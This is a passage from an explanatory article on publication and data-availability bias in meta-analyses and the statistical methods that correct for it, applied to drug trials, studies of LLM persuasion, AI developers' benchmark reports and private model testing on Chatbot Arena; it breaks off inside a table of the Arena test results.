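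|---|---|---|
| Three that shared raw data | 0.18 | 0.03 to 1.03 |
| All seven | 0.48 | 0.24 to 0.95 |

The odds of a leak were 82% lower with staples in the three trials that shared data, but only 52% lower across all seven trials. The smaller estimate is more certain, because the interval for the three trials was so wide that it ran from a 97% reduction to a slight increase. The interval for all seven narrowly rules out the possibility of no effect. Someone who read only the raw-data result could have concluded that staples had no proven benefit, or that their benefit was very large.

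We can use the figures in the table to roughly reconstruct the pooled result of the four trials that did not share data. With inverse-variance weights on the log odds ratio, the three sharing trials carry only about 15% of the total weight. The other four must have had a pooled odds ratio of about 0.57, with an interval of roughly 0.27 to 1.21. This result is inconclusive, as is that of the three sharing trials, but the combined result of all seven is conclusive.

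The three trials were so imprecise that chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between the two groups (0.18 and 0.57) about a quarter of the time. The example therefore shows how much an estimate can change when trials are missing, but it can't show that teams decided whether to share based on their results.

Ahmed and colleagues reanalysed a review of high-dose chemotherapy for lymphoma in which the trials that did not share raw data were more favourable to high doses than those that did. In the ten of 15 trials that shared raw data, the pooled death rate was 14% higher with high doses than with conventional ones (interval 2% lower to 34% higher). Adding published results from four of the other five reduced the difference to 5% (8% lower to 19% higher). The added results strengthened the original conclusion that high doses do not improve survival.

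Missing trials can also hide how much an effect varies. Ahmed's team added two trials to 11 whose investigators had shared data on the timing of anti-clotting drugs for heart attack patients. The pooled odds ratio for good blood flow before the procedure barely changed, from 2.06 to 2.02. But the range in which the true effect would probably fall in a new setting changed from 1.03–4.89 to 0.85–4.81. Because the new range included 1, which means no difference, the reviewers could no longer say that giving the drugs early would be better everywhere.

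### Childhood asthma

*Best step-up treatments for children with uncontrolled asthma* (Cividini, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) compared treatments for children whose inhaled steroids were not working well enough. The reviewers identified 144 eligible trials, and 29 teams supplied raw data. For the other 115 trials, 41 teams did not want to share, 46 did not reply or stopped replying, 24 had problems with the data-sharing agreement, and four had no contact details. The reviewers could extract published summaries for 19 of the 115, so the remaining 96, two thirds of all eligible trials, contributed no data.

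For asthma attacks, Cividini and colleagues ran a network meta-analysis on 27 trials with raw data and 13 with only summaries, then repeated it without those 13. The odds ratios against placebo were more extreme when only raw data were used. They note that this would be expected if trial teams shared data more readily when their results favoured the drug. They found no clear differences in trial design or patients that would explain it. The main conclusions were the same in both analyses, including that a medium-dose steroid plus a long-acting drug that opens the airways was the most promising option.

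The 13 trials that supplied only summary data included 34% of the patients but 49% of the asthma attacks. When an outcome is uncommon, precision depends mainly on the number of events, so a reader told only that the raw data covered two thirds of the patients would have underestimated how much information was missing. Ahmed and colleagues found that reviewers rarely report what share of events their raw data cover.

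The comparison covers only 13 of the trials without raw data. If the 96 trials with no usable results differed from the others, neither version of the analysis would show it.

### Comparing teams that share with teams that do not

Reviewers can check for data availability bias by comparing the results of trials that shared raw data with those of trials that did not. They should use published results for both groups, because if they reanalyse the raw data from one group, some of the difference may come from the reanalysis. The protocol for *Efficacy and moderators of cognitive behavioural therapy versus interpersonal psychotherapy*, a planned review of depression treatments, specifies this comparison in advance, using published effect sizes.

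Tsujimoto, Fujii and colleagues (2020), in *No consistent evidence of data availability bias existed*, made the same comparison across 31 reviews. For each review, they divided the odds ratio from trials whose teams shared data by the odds ratio from trials whose teams did not, so a value below 1 meant a larger benefit in the trials with shared data. The average was 1.01, with a confidence interval of 0.86 to 1.19. After adjusting for differences such as trial size and age, they also found that teams were no more likely to share data from trials with a positive main result than from other trials.

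This is good evidence against a strong bias that always runs in one direction, but weaker evidence about any particular review. In one of the 31, the trials that shared data showed a significantly larger benefit, and in another they showed a significantly smaller one. The team estimated that the ratio in a new review could plausibly be from 0.60 to 1.42. Many of the comparisons were also too small to detect a moderate difference.

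Reviewers can then add the published summaries to the raw data, as in the bowel and asthma examples. Ahmed and colleagues recommend reporting three results where possible: raw data alone, summaries from all the trials, and the two combined. Summaries are not always adequate substitutes for raw data. Tierney compared the two approaches across many cancer trials and found that published hazard ratios, which compare death rates over time, were most likely to match the raw-data results when the trials contained a lot of information. Summaries are also much less useful for showing which patients benefit most, which is often why reviewers request raw data.

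Reviewers should also report what share of the trials and patients they obtained, and why the rest are missing. Tierney and colleagues cite 90% of eligible patients as a suitable target. A gap of 0.20 between released and missing results would shift the estimate by 0.02 if 10% of the weight is missing, and by 0.08 if 40% is missing.

### When leaving trials out helps

A team might refuse to share because its trial was badly run and the records would reveal it. Poor trials often exaggerate benefits, so a synthesis without them can be more accurate. Tsujimoto and colleagues found that trials that shared data were larger and more recent. These trials were also more likely to have hidden the next patient's treatment from the staff enrolling patients, a safeguard against steering healthier patients into one group. In *Endometrial scratching in women undergoing IVF/ICSI*, a review of a fertility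 procedure, the trials that withheld raw data had a higher risk of bias, often because their randomisation was unclear. However, their results were not evidently different from those of the trials that shared it.

Reviewers therefore can't tell from a difference between the two groups which one is closer to the truth. Adding summaries of the missing trials removes bias if those trials were sound, but can introduce some if they were poor. Ahmed and colleagues suggest comparing the groups on quality, length of follow-up and methods. That comparison can also be unfair, because teams that share data often supply a detailed protocol too. Cividini and colleagues could clear up many doubts about the trials with shared data, while the other trials more often kept a rating of "unclear". In *Impact of missing individual patient data on 18 meta-analyses of randomised trials* (2018), the assessors judged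 quality without knowing which trials had raw data available, so a refusal to share could not influence their ratings.

Adding summaries can also make an estimate worse when the published trials are a biased selection. In the earlier hypothetical example where the two filters cancelled out, 50% of the trials whose teams shared data had favourable results, which was the correct proportion. Adding summaries from every trial the reviewers had found would raise that proportion back to 64%. The comparison can detect selection in sharing, but it can't correct for trials that never became public.

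### Trials with no summary

All these checks need at least a published result from the teams that did not share. Of the 631 trials in Tsujimoto's 31 reviews, 264 did not report the outcome that Tsujimoto's team had chosen to compare, so the team could not include them. If a trial has neither raw data nor a summary available, reviewers who know it exists can count it, but they can't estimate how it would change the average. The same is true of an AI test if the developer releases neither the transcripts nor the success rate.

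The best-known medical dispute of this kind concerned oseltamivir, an influenza drug that Roche sells as Tamiflu. Governments stockpiled it for a pandemic, partly because they believed it prevented hospital admissions and complications such as pneumonia. Much of the support came from a 2003 article by Kaiser and colleagues that pooled ten Roche trials, only two of which had appeared in full in journals. A Cochrane review had relied on this article, and in 2009 Keiji Hayashi, a Japanese paediatrician, pointed out that the reviewers had not been able to check the other eight trials.

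The Cochrane team, led by Tom Jefferson, asked Roche for the data. Roche offered access under a confidentiality agreement, which the reviewers refused to sign, and then sent them only parts of its study reports. Roche said in 2009 that it would make the full reports available, but the reviewers did not receive them until 2013, after a long public campaign by the medical journal *BMJ*. In the meantime, they got parts of the reports from the European Medicines Agency.

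Jefferson's team published its review of the full reports in 2014. Oseltamivir shortened adults' symptoms from about 7 days to 6.3, and people who took it as a preventive were less likely to develop symptomatic influenza. The reviewers found no good evidence that it reduced hospital admissions. Patients given the drug reported pneumonia less often, but most trials had not confirmed these cases with a clear diagnosis, and the effect was not significant in trials that used a more detailed diagnostic form. The drug also increased nausea and vomiting. The review therefore removed much of the support for the claims about complications and hospital admissions, which mattered most for stockpiling.

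In 2015 Dobson and colleagues analysed patient records from nine trials in adults and reached a more favourable conclusion about oseltamivir. Roche funded the work through a research foundation. Among patients with confirmed influenza, those on the drug had fewer chest complications that needed antibiotics and fewer hospital admissions. Jefferson's team had based its main conclusions on everyone in the trials, infected or not, partly because the trials confirmed many infections by a rise in antibodies, which oseltamivir may suppress. If it does, the patients counted as infected in the drug and placebo groups are not comparable, even when every patient's record is available.

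## Statistical tests for missing studies, and how well they work

Reviewers usually have only the released results, with no regulator's files to check them against. Statisticians have devised several methods for inferring from those results whether others are missing, and for correcting the pooled estimate. Most of the methods rely on whether smaller studies show larger effects, since missing results are one possible reason for that pattern. It appeared in the worked example from the first section, where the true effect was 0.20 and research teams released all significant positive results and one in five of the rest. The released studies averaged 0.252 if their standard error was 0.1 and 0.320 if it was 0.2, as it would be in smaller studies.

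### Funnel plots and Egger's regression

A funnel plot shows each study as a dot, with its estimated effect on the horizontal axis and its standard error on the vertical axis. The most precise studies are at the top. If nothing is missing and every study estimates the same effect, the dots scatter evenly around the pooled estimate and spread out towards the bottom. If teams withheld small studies with disappointing results, one of the lower corners is empty.

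In *Exploring and accounting for publication bias in mental health*, Mavridis and Salanti drew funnel plots for the antidepressant trials that Turner's team had compared with the FDA's files. The FDA's results scattered roughly evenly around an effect size of 0.31, while the journal results were lopsided. Contour lines on the plot marked where results stop being statistically significant, and the gap in the journal data fell in the non-significant region. This makes publication bias a more likely cause of the lopsided shape than alternatives such as a real difference between small and large trials.

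Researchers are poor at recognising missing studies by eye, so most reviews add a formal test. The most common is Egger's regression, which fits a straight line to the studies:

$$\frac{Y_i}{SE_i}=a+b\,\frac{1}{SE_i}+\text{error}$$

where $Y_i$ is the effect in study $i$. Multiplying through by the standard error gives $Y_i=b+a\,SE_i$, plus error. So $a$ measures how much the effect rises as studies get less precise, and $b$ is the predicted effect in a study so large that its standard error is zero. The test is whether $a$ differs from zero by more than chance would explain. Mavridis and Salanti got a p-value of practically zero for the journal data and 0.10 for the FDA data.

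Small studies often show different effects from large ones even when no studies are missing, so a positive test is not enough to show that studies are missing. For example, a small trial may recruit sicker patients, who have more room to improve. Some effect measures also produce false positives. A log odds ratio, for instance, is mathematically related to its own standard error even when every study is public. Statisticians therefore use the term "small-study effects", of which publication bias is only one cause.

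The test can also miss real bias if there are few studies. No single antidepressant's funnel plot showed a problem, and the pattern appeared only when Mavridis and Salanti put the trials of all 12 drugs on one plot.

### Trim and fill

Duval and Tweedie's trim and fill, published in 2000, estimates how many studies are missing from one side of the funnel and adds substitutes for them. The analyst ranks the $n$ studies by their distance from the pooled estimate, ignoring direction, and adds up the ranks of those above it. If $T$ is that sum, a common estimate of the number of missing studies is

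$$k_0=\frac{4T-n(n+1)}{2n-1}$$

In a symmetrical funnel, the studies above the centre should have about half the rank total, which makes $k_0$ close to zero. If there are ten studies, and the ranks of those above the centre add up to 45 out of a possible 55, $k_0$ is 70 divided by 19, or about 4. The analyst removes the four most extreme high results, recalculates the centre and $k_0$, and repeats the process until $k_0$ stops changing. The analyst then restores the removed studies, adds an invented mirror image of each on the other side of the centre, and averages the whole set to get the corrected estimate.

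Trim and fill assumes that the missing studies are the most extreme ones on one side and that nothing else made the funnel plot lopsided. But under the release rule in the example, a result goes missing because it is not significant, however close it is to the centre. Mavridis and Salanti also cite simulations in which trim and fill performed poorly when the true effect varied a lot between studies. An analyst who treats the studies it invents as real data will also report too narrow a confidence interval.

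### PET and PEESE

Instead of adding studies, an analyst can use the regression line to predict what a perfectly precise study would find. The precision-effect test (PET) does this with Egger's line and takes $b$ as the corrected estimate. The precision-effect estimate with standard error (PEESE) replaces the standard error with its square:

$$\text{PET: } Y_i=b+a\,SE_i\qquad\qquad \text{PEESE: } Y_i=b+a\,SE_i^2$$

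Both methods weight each study by the inverse of its variance. The example has only two sizes of study, so the fitted line passes exactly through the average effect at each size. For PET, the average effect rises from 0.252 to 0.320 as the standard error rises from 0.1 to 0.2, so the slope is 0.68. Extending the line from a standard error of 0.1 down to zero lowers the effect by 0.068, so the corrected estimate is 0.252 − 0.068 = 0.184.

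PEESE uses the squared standard errors, 0.01 and 0.04, so the slope is 0.068 divided by 0.03, or 2.27. Going from 0.01 to zero subtracts 0.023, which gives a corrected estimate of 0.252 − 0.023 = 0.229. The true value is 0.20, so PET corrects too much and PEESE too little, but both come closer than either uncorrected average.

PET would be exactly right if the drug had no effect. The cut-off for significance is 1.96 standard errors, so when the true effect is zero, the bias from selection is proportional to the standard error. The same release rule would then give averages of 0.021 and 0.042, from which PET would estimate an effect of zero and PEESE an effect of 0.014. When the drug has a real effect, the bias is no longer proportional to the standard error, because nearly all the largest studies are significant and their teams withhold almost nothing. The bias then follows a curve that flattens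 as studies get larger, which PEESE fits better. Many analysts therefore run PET first and switch to PEESE if PET finds an effect significantly different from zero.

Neither formula matches the true curve, however, and the result depends on which study sizes exist. In the example, studies with a standard error of 0.05 average 0.202 after selection. If the studies had standard errors of 0.05 and 0.1, PET would give 0.15 and PEESE 0.19. Adding more precise studies would have made PET worse.

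### Selection models

A selection model includes the release rule in the statistics directly. The analyst assumes that each result has a chance of release $w$ that depends on the result, usually on its p-value, and adjusts the likelihood of each released result accordingly:

$$f(Y_i\mid\text{released})=\frac{w(Y_i)\,f(Y_i)}{\int w(y)\,f(y)\,dy}$$

$f$ is the bell curve that results would follow if nothing were withheld. Its centre is the true average effect, and its variance combines chance error and real differences between studies. The denominator is the mean chance of release. The computer then looks for the parameter values that make the released results most likely. R-bloggers' *Correcting bias in meta-analyses* says the simplest common version has three unknowns: the average effect, the spread of true effects, and the chance that a non-significant result gets published.

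Among the larger studies in the example, the public sees 516 significant results averaging 0.277 and 97 non-significant results averaging 0.118. An analyst who knew that teams released one in five of their non-significant results could count each of the 97 five times, which would bring the average back to 0.20. A selection model has to estimate that fraction from the data. It uses the sudden drop in the number of results just below the significance cut-off, where a smooth bell curve should have no drop.

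That estimate is accurate only to the extent that the assumed curve shape and release rule are accurate. It also requires enough non-significant results to estimate how many are missing. Some models, such as Copas and Shi's, instead assume that a study's size and result both affect its chance of publication. The data contain little information about such a rule, so analysts often try several versions.

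Results may also be released in groups rather than one at a time. *The significance gap*, by Žanko and Culina, found that 98.9% of 358 published ecology studies had at least one significant result, although only 49.7% of their individual results were significant. It suggests that a study needs one significant result to be published, but can then report null results freely. The evidence for this is limited, because the paper also calculates that 99.0% of the studies would have had a significant result anyway, given how many results each reported. If the suggestion is right, however, a model that assigns every result its own chance of publication misrepresents how results are selected. A system card that reports dozens of tests would create the same problem.

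### P-curve

P-curve uses only the significant results, so it doesn't require an estimate of how many non-significant ones are missing. If there is no real effect, the significant p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 0.05, so a fifth of them are below 0.01. A real effect concentrates them near zero. In the example's larger studies, 55% of the significant results are below 0.01.

To estimate the effect, the analyst tries different values $\delta$ and calculates for each significant result

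$$q_i(\delta)=\frac{\Pr(\text{estimate}\ge Y_i\mid\delta)}{\Pr(\text{estimate is significant}\mid\delta)}$$

At the correct value of $\delta$, the $q_i$ spread evenly between 0 and 1. In the example, significant results from the larger studies average 0.277. With a standard error of 0.1, only a true effect of 0.20 would produce that average, so the analyst can recover the true effect from the significant results alone.

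To estimate the average effect across all studies, p-curve requires every significant result to have the same chance of release and every study to have the same true effect. It also requires that teams did not try several analyses until one came out significant (p-hacking). Studies rarely all have the same true effect. Suppose the true effect is zero in half the studies and 0.40 in the other half, so that it averages 0.20. With a standard error of 0.1, 98% of the second half reach significance, while only 2.5% of the first half have a significant positive result. The significant studies then have an average true effect of 0.39, and p-curve's estimate is close to that rather than the 0.20 average across all studies.

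*Assumption Checking Prevents Assumption Hacking in Multiverse Meta-Analyses* (2025), on the statistics blog Replication Index, points out that PET and PEESE estimate the average effect in all studies, while p-curve estimates the average effect in the significant ones. The two estimates can therefore differ without either being wrong, which explains some of the contradictory results that reviewers get. For a synthesis, the average over all studies is usually the one that matters.

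### Averaging over methods

Robust Bayesian Meta-Analysis (RoBMA) combines several of these approaches. The analyst fits many models to the same data, gives each a weight for how well it predicted them, and averages their estimates:

$$\hat{\mu}=\sum_k P(M_k\mid\text{data})\,\hat{\mu}_k$$

where $\hat{\mu}_k$ is the estimate from model $M_k$ and the weights add up to 1. The default set, described in *Meta-Analysis with JASP, Part II* (2025), contains six versions of the selection model and regressions of the PET and PEESE kind. Other models in the set assume no publication bias. In the worked example, equal weights on PET and PEESE alone would give 0.21, better than either, because their errors go in opposite directions.

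Averaging across models helps when the analyst doesn't know which release rule applies and one of the models is roughly right. It can't help if all the models share a false assumption. *Beyond Publication-Bias Detection* (2026), which compares bias tests on simulated literatures with varying effects, left RoBMA out of its main comparison because RoBMA recombines familiar methods and adds no new principle for detecting bias. If the release rule is known, as it is in a simulation, one correctly specified selection model may do as well as averaging.

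A fitted model can also show what the missing part of a literature might look like. *Z-Curve Plot* (2025) simulated a literature of 300 studies, 118 of which were lost to publication bias. It fitted RoBMA to only the remaining 182 and used the model to reconstruct the distribution before selection. The reconstruction matched the original 300 in shape. It was more uncertain than it would be for a literature without bias, because the same 182 studies were also needed to estimate the release rule. A simulated release rule is an easier test than a real one, which may not resemble any rule the model includes.

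### How strong selection would have to be

All the corrections so far estimate the bias. A sensitivity analysis leaves its size open and asks how strong selection would need to be to overturn the conclusion. Suppose favourable significant results are $\eta$ times as likely to be released as all others. The analyst then counts each of the other results $\eta$ times:

$$\hat{\mu}(\eta)=\frac{\sum_{\text{favourable}}W_iY_i+\eta\sum_{\text{others}}W_iY_i}{\sum_{\text{favourable}}W_i+\eta\sum_{\text{others}}W_i}$$

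where $W_i$ is the usual weight of each study. The value of $\eta$ at which the estimate reaches zero is the strength of selection that would explain away the whole effect.

For the larger studies in the example, the estimate is 0.252 at $\eta=1$, 0.20 at $\eta=5$ (the true ratio) and 0.15 at $\eta=20$. It never falls below 0.118, the average of the released non-significant results, so selection of this kind, however strong, could not account for the whole effect. This conclusion assumes that the released non-significant results are typical of the withheld ones. If teams hide their worst failures and publish near misses, the method overstates how robust the effect is.

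*Publication bias and p-hacking in the effect of COVID-19 on learning* (2026) includes an analysis of this kind, along with several corrections. The uncorrected average effect of the pandemic on learning was −0.140. The selection model's estimate was much closer to this figure than PEESE's, and its test for publication bias was not significant. A researcher who ran only PEESE would have reported considerable bias, while one who ran only the selection model would have reported hardly any. Showing results for a range of assumed selection ratios at least lets readers see how much the conclusion depends on the ratio chosen.

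### The antidepressant trials as a test with a known answer

The antidepressant trials are one of the few real cases where a correction can be compared with the fuller record. *Novel methods to deal with publication biases* (Moreno, Sutton and colleagues, 2009) corrected the journal data by regressing each trial's effect on its variance, as PEESE does. The corrected estimate was similar to the one from the FDA's data. It was also closer to the FDA estimate than the trim and fill estimate was, according to the paper's discussion, which Palmer, Peters and colleagues (2009) reproduce in *Contour enhanced funnel plots for meta-analysis*.

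Mavridis and Salanti later applied other methods to the same trials, and to the FDA's own results as a check:

| Method | Journal data | FDA data |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Trim and fill | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Egger's line extended to a standard error of zero (PET) | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| Copas selection model with expert opinion | 0.35 | 0.28 |

Trim and fill added 18 studies to the journal data, close to the 23 that were missing, but removed only half the inflation. It also added eight studies to the FDA data, where presumably nothing was missing. PET overcorrected the journal estimate so much that the upper end of its confidence interval, 0.24, was well below the FDA's figure. It also reduced the FDA estimate by about a third. A typical trial had a standard error of about 0.16, so PET had to extend its regression line far beyond most of the data to reach a standard error of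 zero.

For the selection model, Mavridis and Salanti asked nine psychiatrists how likely a trial was to be published. On average, they answered 35% to 45% for a trial with 40 patients per group and 75% to 85% for one with 400. But Turner's team had found that unpublished trials were about as large as published ones. The model removed only 0.06 of the 0.10 inflation, perhaps partly because the psychiatrists believed small trials were less likely to be published.

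Most corrections also don't model selective reporting, which caused part of the inflation. Moreno and colleagues think one contributor was switching from analysing all patients assigned to a treatment to analysing only those who followed it as planned.

It is debatable how much credit the regression deserves. Following the common rule of using PEESE when PET is significant would have led to the right method here, since PET's interval of 0.03 to 0.24 excluded zero. But the two methods differ only in whether the standard error is squared, and PEESE's estimate was near the truth while PET's was less than half of it. Moreno's team also cautioned that this was a single dataset, that they had assumed the FDA's data were unbiased, and that their methods might not suit safety outcomes. Companies have a reason to suppress significant harms, whereas the methods assume that nonsignificant results are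 the ones suppressed.

### Simulations and replications

In a simulation, the researcher chooses the true effect and the release rule, so the right answer is known. *Using Monte Carlo Experiments to Select Meta-Analytic Estimators* (Hong and Reed, 2020) compared eleven estimators in 1,620 simulated settings, which varied the size of the effects, how much they differed between studies, and how results were selected. Hong and Reed propose using such simulations to choose an estimator for a particular situation. A large comparison by Carter and colleagues (2019) likewise found no method that was consistently best. Simulations of detection tests have also found no consistently best test, and all the tests did poorly when true effects varied or when few studies of any kind were published.

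The preferred method varies with the setting. *Adjusting for publication bias in meta-analysis with continuous outcomes* (2024) prefers PET-PEESE, partly because it coped with unequal variances. *Carter et al. (2019)* (Replication Index, 2025) reran one of Carter's settings, with a true effect of 0.20 and some p-hacking. PET estimates averaged 0.09, and none of the confidence intervals contained the true value. However, PET always rejected an effect of zero, so an analyst following the usual rule would have gone on to use PEESE. A selection model estimated the effect without bias and also detected the p-hacking from an excess of barely significant results.

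Many simulation studies come from researchers introducing a new method, who may choose settings that suit it. *Living Synthetic Benchmarks* (2025) observes that the main studies also shared few methods and little simulated data, which makes their results hard to compare. It proposes a shared collection of simulated data and methods that researchers keep adding to. A new method would then be tested in settings that its inventors did not choose.

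Real replications are a harsher test. *Comparing meta-analyses and preregistered multiple-laboratory replication projects* (Kvarven, Strømland and Johannesson, 2019) compared 15 psychology meta-analyses with large replications on the same topics, each run by a group of laboratories. The laboratories preregistered their plans and published whatever they found, so publication bias could not affect their results. In 12 of the 15 pairs, the meta-analysis and the replication differed significantly. On average, the effects in the meta-analyses were almost three times as large as those in the replications.

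Kvarven and colleagues then tried three corrections. *No Need to Choose*, a Bayesian Spectacles post introducing RoBMA, quotes their conclusion that correcting for bias did not substantively improve the results. Trim and fill and the three-parameter selection model gave estimates close to the uncorrected ones. PET-PEESE lowered the estimates but was much less able to detect real effects.

Publication bias may not explain the whole gap. A replication usually repeats one version of an experiment, while a meta-analysis pools many, some of which may really work better. Critics who reanalysed the 15 pairs also argue that the meta-analyses were informative about the replication results. Even so, the comparison gives little reason to think a correction can make a biased literature as trustworthy as a complete one.

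### The data these methods need

A common recommendation is to run Egger's test only with at least ten studies, which is a low minimum. Suppose the public sees five studies of each size from the example. The expected difference between the two groups is 0.068, but chance alone produces differences of about 0.1, so Egger's test would detect the bias only about one time in ten. Detecting it 80% of the time would take roughly 190 studies.

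With so few studies, a correction can also do more harm than good. The following figures give the typical error of each estimate, combining bias and chance, if half the released studies are of each size:

| Released studies | No correction | PET | PEESE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.075 | 0.125 | 0.067 |
| 100 | 0.067 | 0.042 | 0.035 |

With ten studies, PET is usually further from the truth than the biased average, and PEESE is only slightly better than no correction. With 100 studies, both are much better. The example overstates how well these corrections work, because all its studies share one true effect and vary in size by an amount that suits both methods.

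The studies also have to be independent, since ten results from one team may all reflect the same decision about what to release. They must vary in precision, or there is no line to fit, and they must address the same question. If the small studies tested one treatment and the large studies another, a difference between them isn't evidence of missing results.

### Persuasion by language models

A few AI topics now have enough experiments for these tests, including whether large language models, the systems behind chatbots, persuade people better than humans do. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 12 comparisons from seven studies with 17,422 participants. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations in favour of the models, with a confidence interval of −0.05 to 0.09. The search ended in May 2025 and the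 models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the result applies only to older systems.

The two tests for missing studies disagreed. Egger's test was significant (p = 0.018), but trim and fill added no studies. Hölbling and colleagues took these results together as a sign that the risk of publication bias was low. That seems too confident, because they attributed 76% of the variation between results to real differences rather than chance, and trim and fill is unreliable when effects vary that much.

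The Egger result doesn't show that studies are missing either. The three largest comparisons, with about 3,900 to 4,500 participants each, came from two papers. In one, Claude argued about politics in conversation, and in the other, GPT-3 wrote short propaganda texts. The two smallest, with 300 participants each, used GPT-4 in debates. If these models or formats differ in persuasiveness, small and large studies will show different effects even if every result is public. Twelve comparisons from seven studies are too few to tell whether the Egger result comes from such differences or from missing studies.

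This literature also has no obviously unfavourable result. Journals might be as willing to publish a paper showing that AI does better than human persuaders as one showing that it does worse. The results most likely to stay unpublished would then be those near zero. Losing them would hardly change the average, but it would exaggerate how much the effect varies from study to study.

Hölbling's team excluded four of the eleven otherwise eligible papers because they lacked the statistics needed to calculate an effect, and their authors did not supply enough when asked. Neither test can detect whether the results of those four differed from those of the seven that remained.

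Reviews of this kind may soon become much more common. *AutoSynthesis* (2026) describes a system in which AI agents carry out an entire meta-analysis, and its material includes several studies of persuasion. The system calculates Egger's p-value and the number of studies that trim and fill would add, then has a language model interpret them in two or three sentences. But interpreting a conflict like the one in the persuasion studies requires knowing who the participants were, what each model did and which papers were left out.

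### Developers' benchmark scores

The persuasion studies at least came from separate experiments of different sizes, which is seldom true of the results AI developers release about their own models. A report on four developers covers only four release policies, however many models each developer tested. If one developer withholds bad scores, that affects all its models together, and treating them as independent studies would greatly exaggerate the evidence.

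Benchmarks also have a fixed number of tasks, so every model's score has nearly the same precision. The remaining differences come from the score itself. On a benchmark of 500 independent tasks, a model that passes a share $s$ of them has a standard error of $\sqrt{s(1-s)/500}$, which is 2.2 percentage points for a score of 50% and 1.3 points for a score of 90%. High scores are therefore more precise, and Egger's test can indicate missing studies even when every score is public. PET would give an absurd estimate here, because a line through these two scores, extended to a standard error of zero, predicts a score of about 150%.

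The models don't share a true score either. The benchmark is run to measure how they differ, so their scores have no common value to form a funnel around. A developer also has little reason to care whether a score is significantly different from zero. It's more likely to compare the score with a rival's or its own previous model's, so a selection model based on p-values would use the wrong cut-off.

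Selection may also run in the opposite direction for dangerous capabilities, as Moreno's team warned about safety outcomes. Suppose the effect in the 0.20 example is a danger, and teams release every nonsignificant result but only one in five significant ones. The larger released studies would then average 0.146 and the smaller ones 0.153. Both averages are far below the true 0.20, but they are almost equal, so Egger's test would have almost nothing to detect. PET and PEESE would both give 0.14, slightly further from the truth than before.

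A sensitivity analysis can allow for this if the analyst reverses it and gives the released danger findings more weight. Among the larger studies, counting each of the 103 released significant results five times brings the average back to 0.20. But an analyst of AI tests would have to guess how many times to count each finding, and the method would fail if developers had withheld every significant finding, because there would be none to count.

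## Chatbot Arena: private variants and unpublished scores

When developers withhold results about their own models, there is little data for statistical tests to analyze. Researchers could still count some of the hidden results on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard for language models, because the private tests ran on a website anyone can visit. Academics launched the site in May 2023, and its operators have since renamed it LMArena and then Arena.

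### From votes to scores

A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. The site calls this a battle. Simply counting wins would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents, so the operators use the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians also apply to sports. It gives each model $i$ a strength $\beta_i$ and assumes that

$$P(i\text{ beats }j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{\beta_j-\beta_i}}$$

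A computer finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most likely, then converts them to a more readable scale:

$$\text{Arena score}=1000+\frac{400}{\ln 10}\,\beta$$

A model's expected win rate against another depends only on the gap between their scores. A 100-point lead implies a 64% win rate, and a 17-point lead implies 52%. The gap can be estimated even if the two models never faced each other, as long as a chain of other opponents connects them.

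Rating each model with a single number is a simplification. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1.8 million Arena votes in *Similar Models, Broken Odds* and found that votes between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as the formula predicts. Correcting for this barely changed the order of the leaderboard, but a developer using the formula to compare two of its own near-copies would underestimate how clearly voters prefer one.

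### Counting the hidden variants

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) audited the leaderboard in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, using records of 2 million battles covering 243 models from 42 developers. The operators leave private tests out of the data they publish, so the team also collected its own sample. From January to March 2025, the team used a script to start about 150 battles a day and ask the models who they were and who had trained them. The site discards votes when a model reveals its identity, so these battles should not have affected the scores.

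The team attributed 27 private variants to Meta, 10 to Google and 7 to Amazon. Meta was testing its variants shortly before releasing its Llama 4 models. The team found another 16 Meta variants on Arena's separate leaderboard for models that handle images.

These counts are approximate. Seven of the 27 variants attributed to Meta were identified from four or fewer answers each, and models can be wrong about who made them. Some of the operators' own experimental models answered that they were ChatGPT. The script found 14 private models that the team could not attribute to anyone, and it may have missed others. For example, it found six Cohere variants while the operators counted nine, although some of those may have appeared after the script stopped.

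Cohere has its own models on the leaderboard, and eight of the paper's 13 authors worked there. They disclose this and say they began the study after noticing that one of their models appeared in fewer battles than its rivals.

The audit shows that developers ran many tests whose scores the public never saw, but not what those scores were or whether Meta released the highest-scoring variant. Estimates of the size of the resulting bias therefore have to come from theory or experiments.

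### The highest of several noisy scores

Suppose a developer tests $N$ equally strong variants and publishes only the highest score. Each measured score is the true score $\mu$ plus a normally distributed random error with standard deviation $\sigma$.

With two variants, the higher score equals the average of the two plus half the gap between them. The gap between two such scores averages $2\sigma/\sqrt{\pi}$, so the higher one exceeds $\mu$ by $\sigma/\sqrt{\pi}$, or $0.56\sigma$, on average. With more variants, the chance that all $N$ scores fall less than $x$ standard deviations above $\mu$ is $\Phi(x)^N$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the chance that any one does. The expected maximum is therefore

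$$E[\max]=\mu+\sigma m_N,\qquad m_N=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}x\,N\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{N-1}\,dx$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard bell curve. The multiplier $m_N$ is 1.54 for 10 variants, 1.87 for 20, 2.00 for 27 and 2.25 for 50. It grows slowly, so the first few extra variants add most of the bias. Singh and colleagues use $\sqrt{2\ln N}$ in place of $m_N$. That is an upper limit rather than the average, and at 50 variants it is 24% too high.

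The remaining quantity, $\sigma$, depends on the number of votes. When two models are equally strong, $n$ votes give $\beta$ a standard error of $2/\sqrt{n}$, or $347/\sqrt{n}$ points on the Arena scale. That is 6.3 points after 3,000 votes and 11 points after 1,000. If Meta's 27 variants had been equally strong, publishing the highest score would have overstated the model's strength by about 13 points with 3,000 votes per variant, or 22 points with 1,000.

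### Two pairs of test models

Singh's team also tried the strategy on the live leaderboard. In March 2025 they submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model, without telling the operators that they were the same. They also submitted two different variants of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, each of which had done slightly better than the other on some benchmarks.

| Pair | Higher score | Lower score | Gap | Models ranked between them |
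|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical copies | 1069 (±19/23) | 1052 (±21/22) | 17 | 4 |
| Different variants | 1097 (±29/25) | 1059 (±18/23) | 38 | 9 |

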